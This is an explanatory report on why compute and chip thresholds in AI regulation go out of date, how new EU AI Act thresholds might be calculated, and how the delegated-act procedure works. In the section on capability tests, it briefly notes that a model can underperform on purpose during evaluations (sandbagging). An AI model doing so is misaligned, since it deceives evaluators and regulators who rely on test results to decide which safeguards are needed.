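# How AI rules are revised as AI capabilities advance and spread

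## Why AI rules use thresholds and why the thresholds go out of date

Since the early 2020s, governments have been writing rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and the computer chips that train them. The European Union's 2024 AI Act places duties on the companies that develop such models. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency that writes and administers export controls on civilian goods with military uses ("dual-use" goods). Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement, 42 states keep common lists of arms and dual-use goods and agree to control exports of everything on them.

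Much of AI law applies only above a set level, called a threshold. AI changes faster than most lawmaking, so a threshold that covers the right models or chips one year may cover the wrong ones two years later, and officials then have to revise it. These revisions are often contested, partly because people who agree that a threshold is out of date may disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

### What a threshold has to do

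Regulators need thresholds because developers release far more AI models than any public office could test, and a law requiring safety tests of every model would burden students and small firms for little gain. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which officials compare some quantity with a set value and give more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Under US law, the Federal Reserve supervises banks more closely once they have $250 billion in assets. EU law applies more scrutiny to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In both cases the number is a proxy for something harder to observe, such as the damage a bank's failure would do. Because risk rises gradually and a threshold is a sharp line, some nearly identical cases will always be treated differently.

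The quantity a threshold measures has to track the risk. Bommasani and colleagues advise against counting a developer's employees, for example. A small company can build a hugely influential model, as DeepSeek did in China, while the rule would cover a large firm in another industry that is only trying AI out. The regulator and the company also need to know the quantity early. A developer can estimate a training run's computation when it budgets for the run, but it learns how many people use the model only after release, when it is too late to require care over the training data.

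These considerations explain why AI laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends this choice in detail. Experiments have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's error on its training task, and models with lower error tend to have wider abilities. Heim and Koessler also argue that evading a threshold is partly self-defeating, because a developer that trains with less compute generally gets a weaker and therefore less risky model.

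That last argument has lost some force since 2024. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to build a model with leading capabilities while staying under the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding an existing model, or using more computation at "inference", when the model answers questions. The EU threshold does not count inference. Regulators also cannot easily check what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical means of verifying reported compute. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter to EU leaders that asked the EU to build one. The lack of verification matters because rules that leave companies to decide whether they are covered have a poor record. Bommasani and colleagues cite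 an earlier New York rule on AI as a warning of "widespread null compliance".

### The EU, US and Wassenaar thresholds

The AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A thousand Nvidia A100s, a common training chip of the early 2020s, could do roughly that much in a year at full speed, by Heim and Koessler's figures. The Act presumes that a model above this level is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, its category for the most capable general-purpose models. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, unless it can show that the model does not pose systemic risk.

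US chip controls set a threshold for total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Companies need a BIS licence to export chips at or above the threshold to China and certain other destinations. BIS can refuse the licence or attach conditions to it.

The Wassenaar list sets performance thresholds for computers and electronic components, whether or not anyone uses them for AI. Members agree to require an export licence, under their own laws, for products above a threshold. Each state decides whether to grant the licence, and no central body can overrule it.

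### Two movements in opposite directions

The capability frontier is what the most capable AI models can do at a given date. Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more developers and users as it becomes cheaper or as a developer releases it openly. Both go on at once, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a small model of how they connect. A developer's investment *i* buys an amount of compute *b*, and that compute yields a level of performance *p*:

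b = f_h(i)
p = f_a(b)

Here f_h is how much computation a dollar buys, and f_a is how well the training algorithms use it. Both improve over time, so the same budget produces a better model each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. A model of given quality also takes a smaller budget each year, which they call the access effect. Large spenders tend to reach new abilities first, and smaller ones follow.

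A training-compute threshold stays fixed while chips get cheaper and budgets grow. More developers can afford to train models above it, and the largest developers move far beyond it, so models above the threshold stop being exceptional. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler identified only a handful of models above 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the figure at about 30 by April 2025 and forecast that each year would add more than the last. Duties that lawmakers wrote for a few leading models then also apply to ordinary ones, and the regulator has to divide its staff among all of them.

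In 2025, France and Germany pressed the EU to raise its threshold for "systemic" AI models to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 floating-point operations.

Better algorithms cause the opposite error, because they let a developer reach a given performance with less compute. An ability that first appeared in a model well above the threshold later turns up in models below it. Pilz and colleagues give a small-scale example, in which cheaper hardware also played a part. Training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For AI models in general, *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes estimates that the compute needed for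 a given level of capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Even at the 3-fold rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP takes about a ninth as much two years later. Open release brings abilities below the threshold even sooner, because a developer who starts from someone else's finished model may never use enough compute to come near it.

When a rule that once covered every model with a dangerous ability starts to miss some, *The Closing Window* proposes lowering the threshold.

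A single threshold can be too low and too high at the same time. Heim and Koessler point out that algorithmic progress alone gives reasons both for and against lowering a threshold. It allows models below the threshold to have risky abilities, but it also puts capable models within reach of startups and academics, who would bear the burden of a lower threshold.

Which error matters more depends on what the rule is for. If lawmakers want to watch the leading models, whatever those models can do, the threshold should rise as the leading models advance. Much of the AI Act's language fits this aim. The European Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", though it also includes other models with an equivalent impact. If lawmakers want to catch a particular danger, such as help with designing a biological weapon, the threshold should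 fall as models with that ability become cheaper to train.

Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as the upper limit on how fast a compute threshold needs to fall, since society may learn to cope with a given ability in the meantime. For example, a model that finds software flaws does less harm once defenders have used a better model to fix them. This may not happen in biology, where Pilz and colleagues expect that attackers could keep the advantage.

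Chip thresholds can also turn out too low or too high. Ordinary products for gaming or office work eventually pass a fixed performance figure, which is a reason to raise it. But buyers can link many slower chips together, a gap Ansari notes in the US controls, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. Both are reasons to lower it.

### Fixed numbers and capability tests

A fixed-number rule uses a stated quantity, such as 10^25 FLOP, as its threshold, while a capability-based rule uses something a model can demonstrably do.

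A town that worries about dog bites could require a muzzle on every dog over 20 kilograms, or on every dog that snaps at a stranger in a supervised test. Weight takes a minute to check, and an owner can predict it when choosing a breed, but a weight rule covers placid Labradors and misses fierce terriers. The test checks for the behavior the town cares about, but it needs examiners, cannot be done until there is a dog to examine, and works only if the dog behaves during the test as it does at home.

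Heim and Koessler judge that a model's capabilities are more closely related to its risk than its training compute is, but are harder to measure. Nobody can test capabilities before training starts, and testers struggle to prove that an ability is absent. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. A company can choose tests that suit it, and a model can underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

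The EU AI Act's *Article 51* contains both kinds of rule. Its first paragraph puts a model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", judged by technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The second presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The compute threshold is therefore a legal proxy for capability, and a model below it can still qualify. Leading developers rely on capabilities more directly. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in which tested capabilities trigger stronger controls.

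Rules based on capability may not stay accurate longer than rules based on training compute. A cheap model that can break into computer networks fails the same test as an expensive one, so dangerous models don't fall below the threshold as they become cheaper to build. But in time ordinary models will have the ability too, and by then society may have adapted to it. Heim and Koessler rate how often each measure would need updating, and they give both training compute and capability tests a "medium". They made that judgement in 2024, when tests for dangerous capabilities were about a year old, and did not base it on a count of actual revisions. They advise using compute as an inexpensive first filter and capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Bommasani and colleagues also see compute as an initial filter, if regulators use it at all.

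### Timing a revision

With either kind of rule, someone has to notice that the threshold is wrong, and someone with the legal power has to change it. The trigger is the event, person or body that starts a revision. Recognition time runs from the event that made the rule inaccurate to a formal proposal or decision to change it. Procedure time runs from that proposal or decision to the date the changed rule becomes binding. An invented case with a chip threshold shows how to count these two periods.

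| Date | What happens | What it marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | A chip just under the threshold goes on sale and does the work the rule was written to restrict | Recognition time starts |
| 10 June | A legislator's letter leads the agency to open a review | Trigger |
| 1 September | The agency formally proposes a lower threshold | Recognition time ends at 184 days; procedure time starts |
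| 1 December | The lower threshold binds exporters | Procedure time ends at 91 days |

The rule had been wrong for 101 days before anything triggered a revision. This recognition time is worth counting separately from the time the procedure takes, because the two have different remedies. Better monitoring or a fixed review date can shorten recognition, while a lighter procedure can shorten the revision itself.

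The EU threshold's revision is hard to time because, unlike a chip launch, the threshold's going out of date was gradual, as one model after another crossed it. Anyone who times the revision has to choose a starting date and state it. One reasonable choice is 30 July 2025, when Bertuzzi reported that the threshold was seen as outdated and that the Commission would brief member states in September on plans to update it. That was three days before the duties attached to the threshold began to apply, according to the dates in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

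Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported on 9 April that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Counted from July 2025, recognition time had by then passed eight months and had not ended. It would be longer if counted from an earlier point, such as the first months in which many models exceeded the threshold.

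Governments and experts had asked for a change, but their requests had not yet started a revision. Article 51 leaves revision to the Commission, which can amend the threshold by delegated act, a measure that changes non-essential parts of an EU law unless Parliament or the Council objects. The article requires the Commission to do so "when necessary" but sets no date by which it must check whether a change is needed.

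## How to tell that a threshold is out of date and calculate a new one

Article 51 does not define what makes a change to the threshold "necessary". A regulator has reason to raise the threshold if more models exceed it, if the largest training run moves further above it, or if tests repeatedly find that models above it are harmless. Tests that find dangerous models below the threshold are a reason to lower it.

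### Signs that a threshold is out of date

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It lists 22 more that it believes are below that level but cannot rule out. Two of the 33 exceed 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI separately names xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run, which brings the number of known models above 10^26 to three. Because the list ends in mid-2025, these counts are minimums for late 2026.

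Epoch's estimates of training compute are also rough. Only nine of the 33 are high-precision. Epoch infers many of the others from benchmark scores or from the hardware a developer owns. When Epoch tried the benchmark method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

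When EU negotiators agreed the AI Act in December 2023, the largest known model was Google's Gemini Ultra, trained with about five times the threshold amount of compute. The largest is now Grok 4, at about fifty times. But the largest run need not produce the most capable model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. (Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.) If a regulator ties its threshold to the largest run, one developer's inefficient run can raise the threshold for everyone.

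When evaluations consistently find minimal risk in the models a threshold covers, the regulator may be spending effort on the wrong models. Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla advise raising the threshold in that case, in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. This approach requires tests good enough to find danger where it exists. The researchers judged that the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP already covered too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and recommended 10^26. They based this on expert judgement, not a count of test results.

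A threshold may be out of date when models below it gain an ability that only models above it used to have. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 at what Epoch AI presumes was a fraction of the development cost. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes o1 but not R1. A dangerous ability could appear below the threshold in the same way. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, studied security patches that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Before treating this as evidence against the threshold, a regulator would need to know how much compute was used to train GLM 5.3, because the threshold already covers the model if the total was more than 10^25 FLOP.

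### Forecasts of how many models will qualify

Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Above 10^26 they forecast 81, with an interval of 45 to 148. Their method starts from the supply of compute:

1. They project the compute that all AI work will use, which grows about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of 3.4, from an analysis of chip supply, and 6.3, the historical growth in training compute. The lower figure gets three times the weight.
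2. They assign 40% of this compute to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.
3. They assume that the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of a year's training compute, and divide compute among model sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took 90%.

Kumar and Manning also estimated how many models would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. The median stays at 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with an interval of 6 to 35. The number is steady because the method splits each year's compute in roughly fixed proportions. If total compute doubles, all the runs roughly double in size, and about the same number stay within a factor of ten of the largest.

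The forecast for 10^25 FLOP implies that models above this threshold will appear much faster than before. The 33 models Epoch counted appeared over about 27 months, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to mid-2025, or roughly 15 a year. Reaching 165 by the end of 2028 would require about 38 a year from mid-2025, and even the bottom of the forecast's interval would require 20 a year.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a second forecast for 10^26 FLOP, with about 10 models above the threshold by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Steady growth between the last two dates would give about 120 at the end of 2028, higher than Kumar and Manning's median but inside their interval. Epoch also projected 10 models by 2027 if investment stalls and 80 if it booms. Only three models have public estimates of training compute above 10^26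 FLOP, far fewer than the median projection, but this doesn't refute the forecast because leading developers now disclose little about training and Epoch's list predates most of the current models.

These counts differ from the number of companies the EU would regulate. Kumar and Manning point out that their count includes models sold only outside the EU and leaves out companies that modify someone else's model, which the law may also cover. The Joint Research Centre study's projections for dates up to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP, which is too wide a range for a regulator to plan its staffing.

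### Deciding what the new number is for

Erben and colleagues start from the threshold's purpose. They want it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they give regulators three main objectives.

One way to set a new threshold is to choose how many of the most compute-intensive models it should cover in each review period. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that a threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would cover 14 to 16 models a year.

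The threshold also has to suit the whole period until the next review. According to Erben and colleagues, training compute grows by a factor of four to five a year, so it roughly doubles over a six-month review period (√4 = 2 and √5 ≈ 2.2). Suppose a regulator wants to cover 15 models and the fifteenth-largest used an amount of compute *L*. A threshold of *L* covers the right number on the first day but too many six months later. A threshold of 2*L* covers too few at first and about the right number at the end. A threshold of 1.4*L* is a compromise that covers somewhat too few models in the first half of the period and somewhat too many in the second.

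The last objective is to match the number of covered models to the number the regulator's skilled staff can assess. If they can assess only eight in a period, a threshold that covers 15 fails this objective, even if all 15 deserve attention.

Erben and colleagues add that developers need warning, because training typically takes two to six months and a change partway through could disrupt their plans. They suggest that regulators publish non-binding ranges for future thresholds. They also compare automatic formulas, scheduled reviews and continuous assessment as ways of keeping thresholds current.

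The threshold of 10^26 FLOP that Erben and colleagues proposed is a little high for covering 10 to 20 models, based on mid-2025 figures. Three models have published estimates above it, and another eight on Epoch's list are known only to exceed 10^25, so the total was between three and eleven. A threshold of 5 × 10^25, a tenth of Grok 4's compute, covers seven models with estimates and at most fifteen in all. The higher threshold makes sense if one expects, as they did, that growth will fill the gap.

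### Working out the number

Suppose the regulator wants the threshold to keep the place it had in December 2023, relative to the largest training runs. It multiplies the old number by the yearly growth in training compute, once for each year:

new threshold = old threshold × (growth per year)^years

At fourfold annual growth, 10^25 grows by a factor of 64 in three years, to 6.4 × 10^26. At fivefold annual growth, it grows by a factor of 125, to about 1.3 × 10^27.

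Now suppose the regulator wants to keep covering every model as able as a 10^25 FLOP model was in December 2023. That ability takes less compute each year, so the regulator divides:

new threshold = old threshold ÷ (efficiency gain per year)^years

If efficiency triples each year, the answer after three years is 10^25 divided by 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23.

Newer estimates change the second result far more than the first. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency comes from a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found a gain of about threefold, but it measured the falling price of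 running models, not the cost of training them. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho (2026) guesses that the gain in training is now about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, if it includes post-training, the later phase in which developers refine a model for particular tasks. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. It measures how quickly the models that need the least compute reach a level of ability that others have already reached.

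| Purpose | Source of the rate | Yearly rate (range) | 10^25 FLOP after three years (range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep pace with the largest runs | Erben and colleagues | × 4 to 5 | 6.4 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Keep pace with the largest runs | Epoch AI, 2026 | × 5 (4 to 6) | 1.3 × 10^27 (6.4 × 10^26 to 2.2 × 10^27) |
| Keep covering a fixed ability | Epoch AI, 2024 | ÷ 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3) | 4.4 × 10^23 (6.8 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24) |
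| Keep covering a fixed ability | Ho, 2026 | ÷ 10 (2 to 50) | 1.0 × 10^22 (8.0 × 10^19 to 1.3 × 10^24) |
| Keep covering a fixed ability | MIRI | ÷ 60 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

A threshold that kept pace with the trend would be 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the training compute of Grok 4, so no model with a known training run would exceed it. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing their size, and growth in the largest training runs may have slowed for a while. According to an Epoch newsletter from September 2025 (listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*), OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Ho wrote in February 2026 that abilities had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. By Epoch's figures, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown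 by only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so training runs cannot grow fivefold a year indefinitely without taking an ever larger share of it. A regulator that projects from the trend should therefore check the result against a count of actual models. Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run gives 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 25 times lower than the trend does.

The figures for a fixed ability are even less certain. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so one chip at full speed would reach Ho's central figure of 10^22 operations in about four months, and the figure at the fast end of Ho's range in less than a day. The efficiency gains measured on leading models probably don't carry all the way down to such small runs. One reason for doubt, which Ho gives, is that if efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million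 times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier, yet the two designs do not look that different.

Ho thinks better training data explains much of the measured gain. Some of the gain also depends on the size of the training run. Ho cites an experiment in which the transformer, the standard design for language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A rate measured on large runs may therefore be wrong for small ones. Errors in the rate also compound. Ho's interval spans a factor of 25 for one year, which would become a factor of five over six months and more than 15,000 over three years. This is a good argument for short review periods.

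### Why one number cannot do both jobs

With Epoch's growth rate and Ho's central estimate, the two calculations give thresholds that differ by a factor of 125,000. The same progress in training methods contributes to this difference through both the performance and access effects that Pilz and colleagues describe.

The lower number would overwhelm the regulator. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, while Erben and colleagues think an authority should closely examine 10 to 20. The higher number would leave out smaller models that can do whatever worried lawmakers in 2023. Keeping the threshold at 10^25 would also leave out such models. On Ho's central estimate, a model trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 could do what would have taken about 10^28 FLOP in late 2023.

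Erben and colleagues would therefore use the compute threshold only to identify the leading models, and rely on Article 51's capability-based rule to cover dangerous smaller ones. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would also cover many old models unless lawmakers added a further condition, such as a date of development. I think this is the right approach, but it depends on somebody testing the models below the threshold.

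### Where training compute stops tracking ability

Even a well-chosen threshold works only as long as training compute indicates what a model can do. Computation at inference weakens that link. *Beyond Training* gives an illustration in which an ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 if it reasons at length or tries many answers. Erben and colleagues would count inference that forms part of training, but not inference by a model's users. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For every move, the search for good play took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and learning from the result took about 10^11, so counting only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the compute.

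Distillation, or training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, lets a developer acquire abilities that someone else paid to develop. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Under the counting rules that Erben and colleagues propose, the compute that trained the teacher does not count towards the student's total. The compute used to run the teacher counts if the teacher responds to the student during training, but not if it writes a reusable set of texts beforehand, partly because nobody could reliably trace the compute behind such texts. One public dataset drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that disclose nothing about their training. However, a recital in the AI Act's explanatory preamble lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count. The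 same model could therefore fall above or below the threshold, depending on which approach the Commission follows.

Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, can make it much more capable with little compute. Erben and colleagues describe a small model whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. Their proposal would let developers leave out techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them, so the compute behind gains like this would usually go uncounted. They warn that compute thresholds will stop working if developers keep reusing old base models and improving them with little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, although GPT-5 was a step in that direction, with a smaller base model and more post-training. OpenAI still used a lot of compute for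 that post-training.

Regulators also depend on what companies report. A developer can calculate its training compute from its hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × share of peak speed achieved

Or it can use the model's design, where a token is a word or part of a word:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Estimates from the hardware and design methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, enough to determine whether a model close to the threshold falls above or below it. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both results and use their geometric mean (the square root of their product).

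Comparing the two results is better at catching careless reporting than at catching fraud. A developer that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP could understate its chips and its training tokens by the same factor and report 9 × 10^24 by both methods. Cloud companies' records could reveal the true total, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need cooperation from other governments or the companies themselves.

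## Changing the EU threshold by delegated act

The European Commission can change the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold without new legislation. An EU law normally begins as a Commission proposal, which the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the 27 member states) may amend and must both approve. According to a Commission FAQ, the AI Act as a whole can be changed only in this way, but the Commission may adapt certain parts itself. These include the list of high-risk uses of AI, which it must review every year, and the systemic-risk threshold, for which the Act requires no yearly review.

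### What the Commission may change

Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The article's two examples of developments that could require a change are algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware, which is a reason to raise it. Ansari notes that the Act gives no formula for changing the threshold.

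The Commission may also add to the benchmarks and indicators for judging whether a model has "high impact capabilities". *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Commission Q&A from early 2025, mentions changing the compute threshold, adding other thresholds, or both. For example, a single delegated act could raise the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP and set a test score that brings dangerous smaller models into the category.

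Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, delegated acts can change only non-essential parts of a law. The European Commission therefore could not use one to abolish the systemic-risk category, cancel the duty to test models or lower the fines. It is less clear whether setting a very high threshold would amount to abolishing the category. At 10^30 FLOP, for example, the Act would presume systemic risk in no existing model. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle such a dispute, because the Commission's own reading of the Act is not authoritative, as it acknowledges in its *General FAQ*.

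### The procedure, step by step

The Commission begins by gathering evidence and drafting a text. Governments, companies and experts may ask for a new threshold, but only the Commission can start the procedure. Before adopting the act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state under Article 97(4). The article sets no minimum time for this and gives the experts no veto. Their governments can still object later, through the Council, so the Commission takes a risk if it treats the consultation as a formality. The Council's first objection to any delegated act was mainly about how the Commission had consulted experts.

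The Commission then publishes the draft for public feedback. According to EUbusiness, an online guide to EU affairs, this normally takes four weeks, but the Commission can skip it if the matter is urgent or if it has already consulted the public. Article 97 does not mention this step. The Commission's own rulebook for law-making, which it revised in April 2026, governs consultations. Civic Space Watch (2026) reported in *EU: Commission deregulation agenda continues with Better Regulation revision* that the new exemptions for "urgency" are broad and unclear, and that civil society groups fear the Commission will use them to avoid consultation.

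After the feedback, the Commission finalizes and adopts the text, again with no time limit. It must notify Parliament and the Council at the same time, which starts the objection period. The European Commission's *Article 97* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, gives them three months. Either can extend the period by three months, and it ends early if both tell the Commission they will not object. The act goes ahead unless one of them objects, but neither can amend it. Under the treaty, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of countries and their population.

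Some EU laws have an urgent procedure, in which a delegated act takes effect immediately and the Commission must repeal it if Parliament or the Council objects. Article 97 has no such procedure, so the objection period can end early only if both institutions consent.

The act then appears in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. It takes effect on the date it specifies, or on the twentieth day after publication if it doesn't specify one.

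The table adds up the steps. Procedure time starts when the Commission formally decides to prepare an act. The law sets no length for preparation or adoption, so the figures for those two steps are assumptions. The fast case also assumes that the Commission publishes the act a week after the objection period ends and that the act takes effect the next day. In the slow case, publication takes two weeks and the act takes effect after the default 20 days.

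| Step | What the rules set | Fast case | Slow case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation and consultation of national experts | Article 97(4): no period | 60 days | 365 days |
| Public feedback | Not in Article 97; normally four weeks | 28 days | 28 days |
| Final text and adoption | No period | 14 days | 91 days |
| Objection period | Article 97(6): three months, plus three if either institution asks | 91 days | 183 days |
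| Publication and entry into force | EU treaty: the date in the act, or the 20th day after publication | 8 days | 34 days |
| Total | | 201 days | 701 days |

The procedure therefore takes between about six and a half months and almost two years. The objection period takes up less than half of the fast case and about a quarter of the slow one. The Commission controls most of the extra time in the slow case. If it skipped public feedback, and Parliament and the Council both consented within 30 days, the fast case would take 112 days.

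Ordinary legislation can be quicker than a slow delegated act, which takes 336 days even without its preparation. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates that law to 8 July, 231 days after the Commission proposed it. But lawmakers were in an unusual hurry, because some of the duties they wanted to postpone were due to start that August. The original AI Act took more than three years.

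The largest training runs keep growing during the procedure. At the four- to fivefold yearly growth that Erben and colleagues give, they would be a little more than twice as large by the end of the fast case and 14 to 22 times as large by the end of the slow one. A threshold chosen on the first day of a slow procedure would be badly out of date when it became binding. The Commission would do better to choose the number when it finalizes the text, and to set it for the date the act will take effect.

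### How the power can end

Lawmakers gave the Commission this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on how it has used the power at least nine months before that period ends, or by about the end of October 2028. The power renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends, or by about the end of April 2029.

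Either institution can also revoke the power at any time. Revocation takes effect the day after the decision is published in the Official Journal, or on a later date that the decision names, and does not affect delegated acts already in force. If Parliament revoked the power today, the threshold would stay at 10^25 FLOP until lawmakers amended the Act. If Parliament revoked it after a delegated act had raised the threshold to 10^26, the new threshold would stay in force until legislation changed it. An institution that opposes a new threshold therefore needs to object during the objection period.

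### What has happened to the number since December 2023

Few models came near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP when EU negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. *Training Compute Thresholds* counted a handful of models above it in July 2024, but only one, Inflection-2 from the US company Inflection AI, had an officially reported training compute figure. In its early 2025 questions and answers, the Commission still said that a handful of companies developed such models.

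By mid-2025, industry was asking for a higher threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called the threshold "too blunt" because it covered less capable models than lawmakers had intended. It asked the Commission to speed up a delegated act raising the threshold to 10^26, ideally before the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. This timing was barely possible, because the act had to reach Parliament and the Council by 2 May to complete a three-month objection period. The paper describes the Code of Practice, a voluntary compliance guide due on the same day, as already delayed, which suggests it was written around or after that date.

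France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84* reported that Germany's new digital ministry was talking to the Commission that summer about avoiding overregulation of AI. Some people who worry more about AI's dangers also supported a change. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was among the experts who favored revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption. These groups did not all want the same result. A government that wants relief for local companies may be satisfied with a higher number alone, while a safety researcher may accept one only if other rules still cover dangerous smaller models.

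The Commission had planned to give the briefing on 18 September 2025 at a meeting of the AI Board, which brings together representatives of the member states. The Board did not meet that day, and the Commission lists no Board meetings between those on 30 June and 24 October 2025. If officials gave the briefing in October, it did not lead to a public commitment in the following months.

The threshold was still under discussion in early 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal Commission note that the news service MLex had seen. The note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, with an act on procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models at the top. It moved the criteria for systemic risk to a list of "de-prioritised" items, though it was uncertain whether the Commission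 had ruled out adopting them in 2026. A review is a weaker commitment than a revision, because it can leave the threshold unchanged. The Commission had still made no commitment in April, when Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

Other work on the AI Act continued over the summer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reported that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had published an FAQ explaining, among other things, how the compute threshold relates to systemic risk. The Digital Omnibus, which simplifies EU digital law, followed in July. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission had preferred to keep the threshold separate from that simplification. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests to companies on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI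 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

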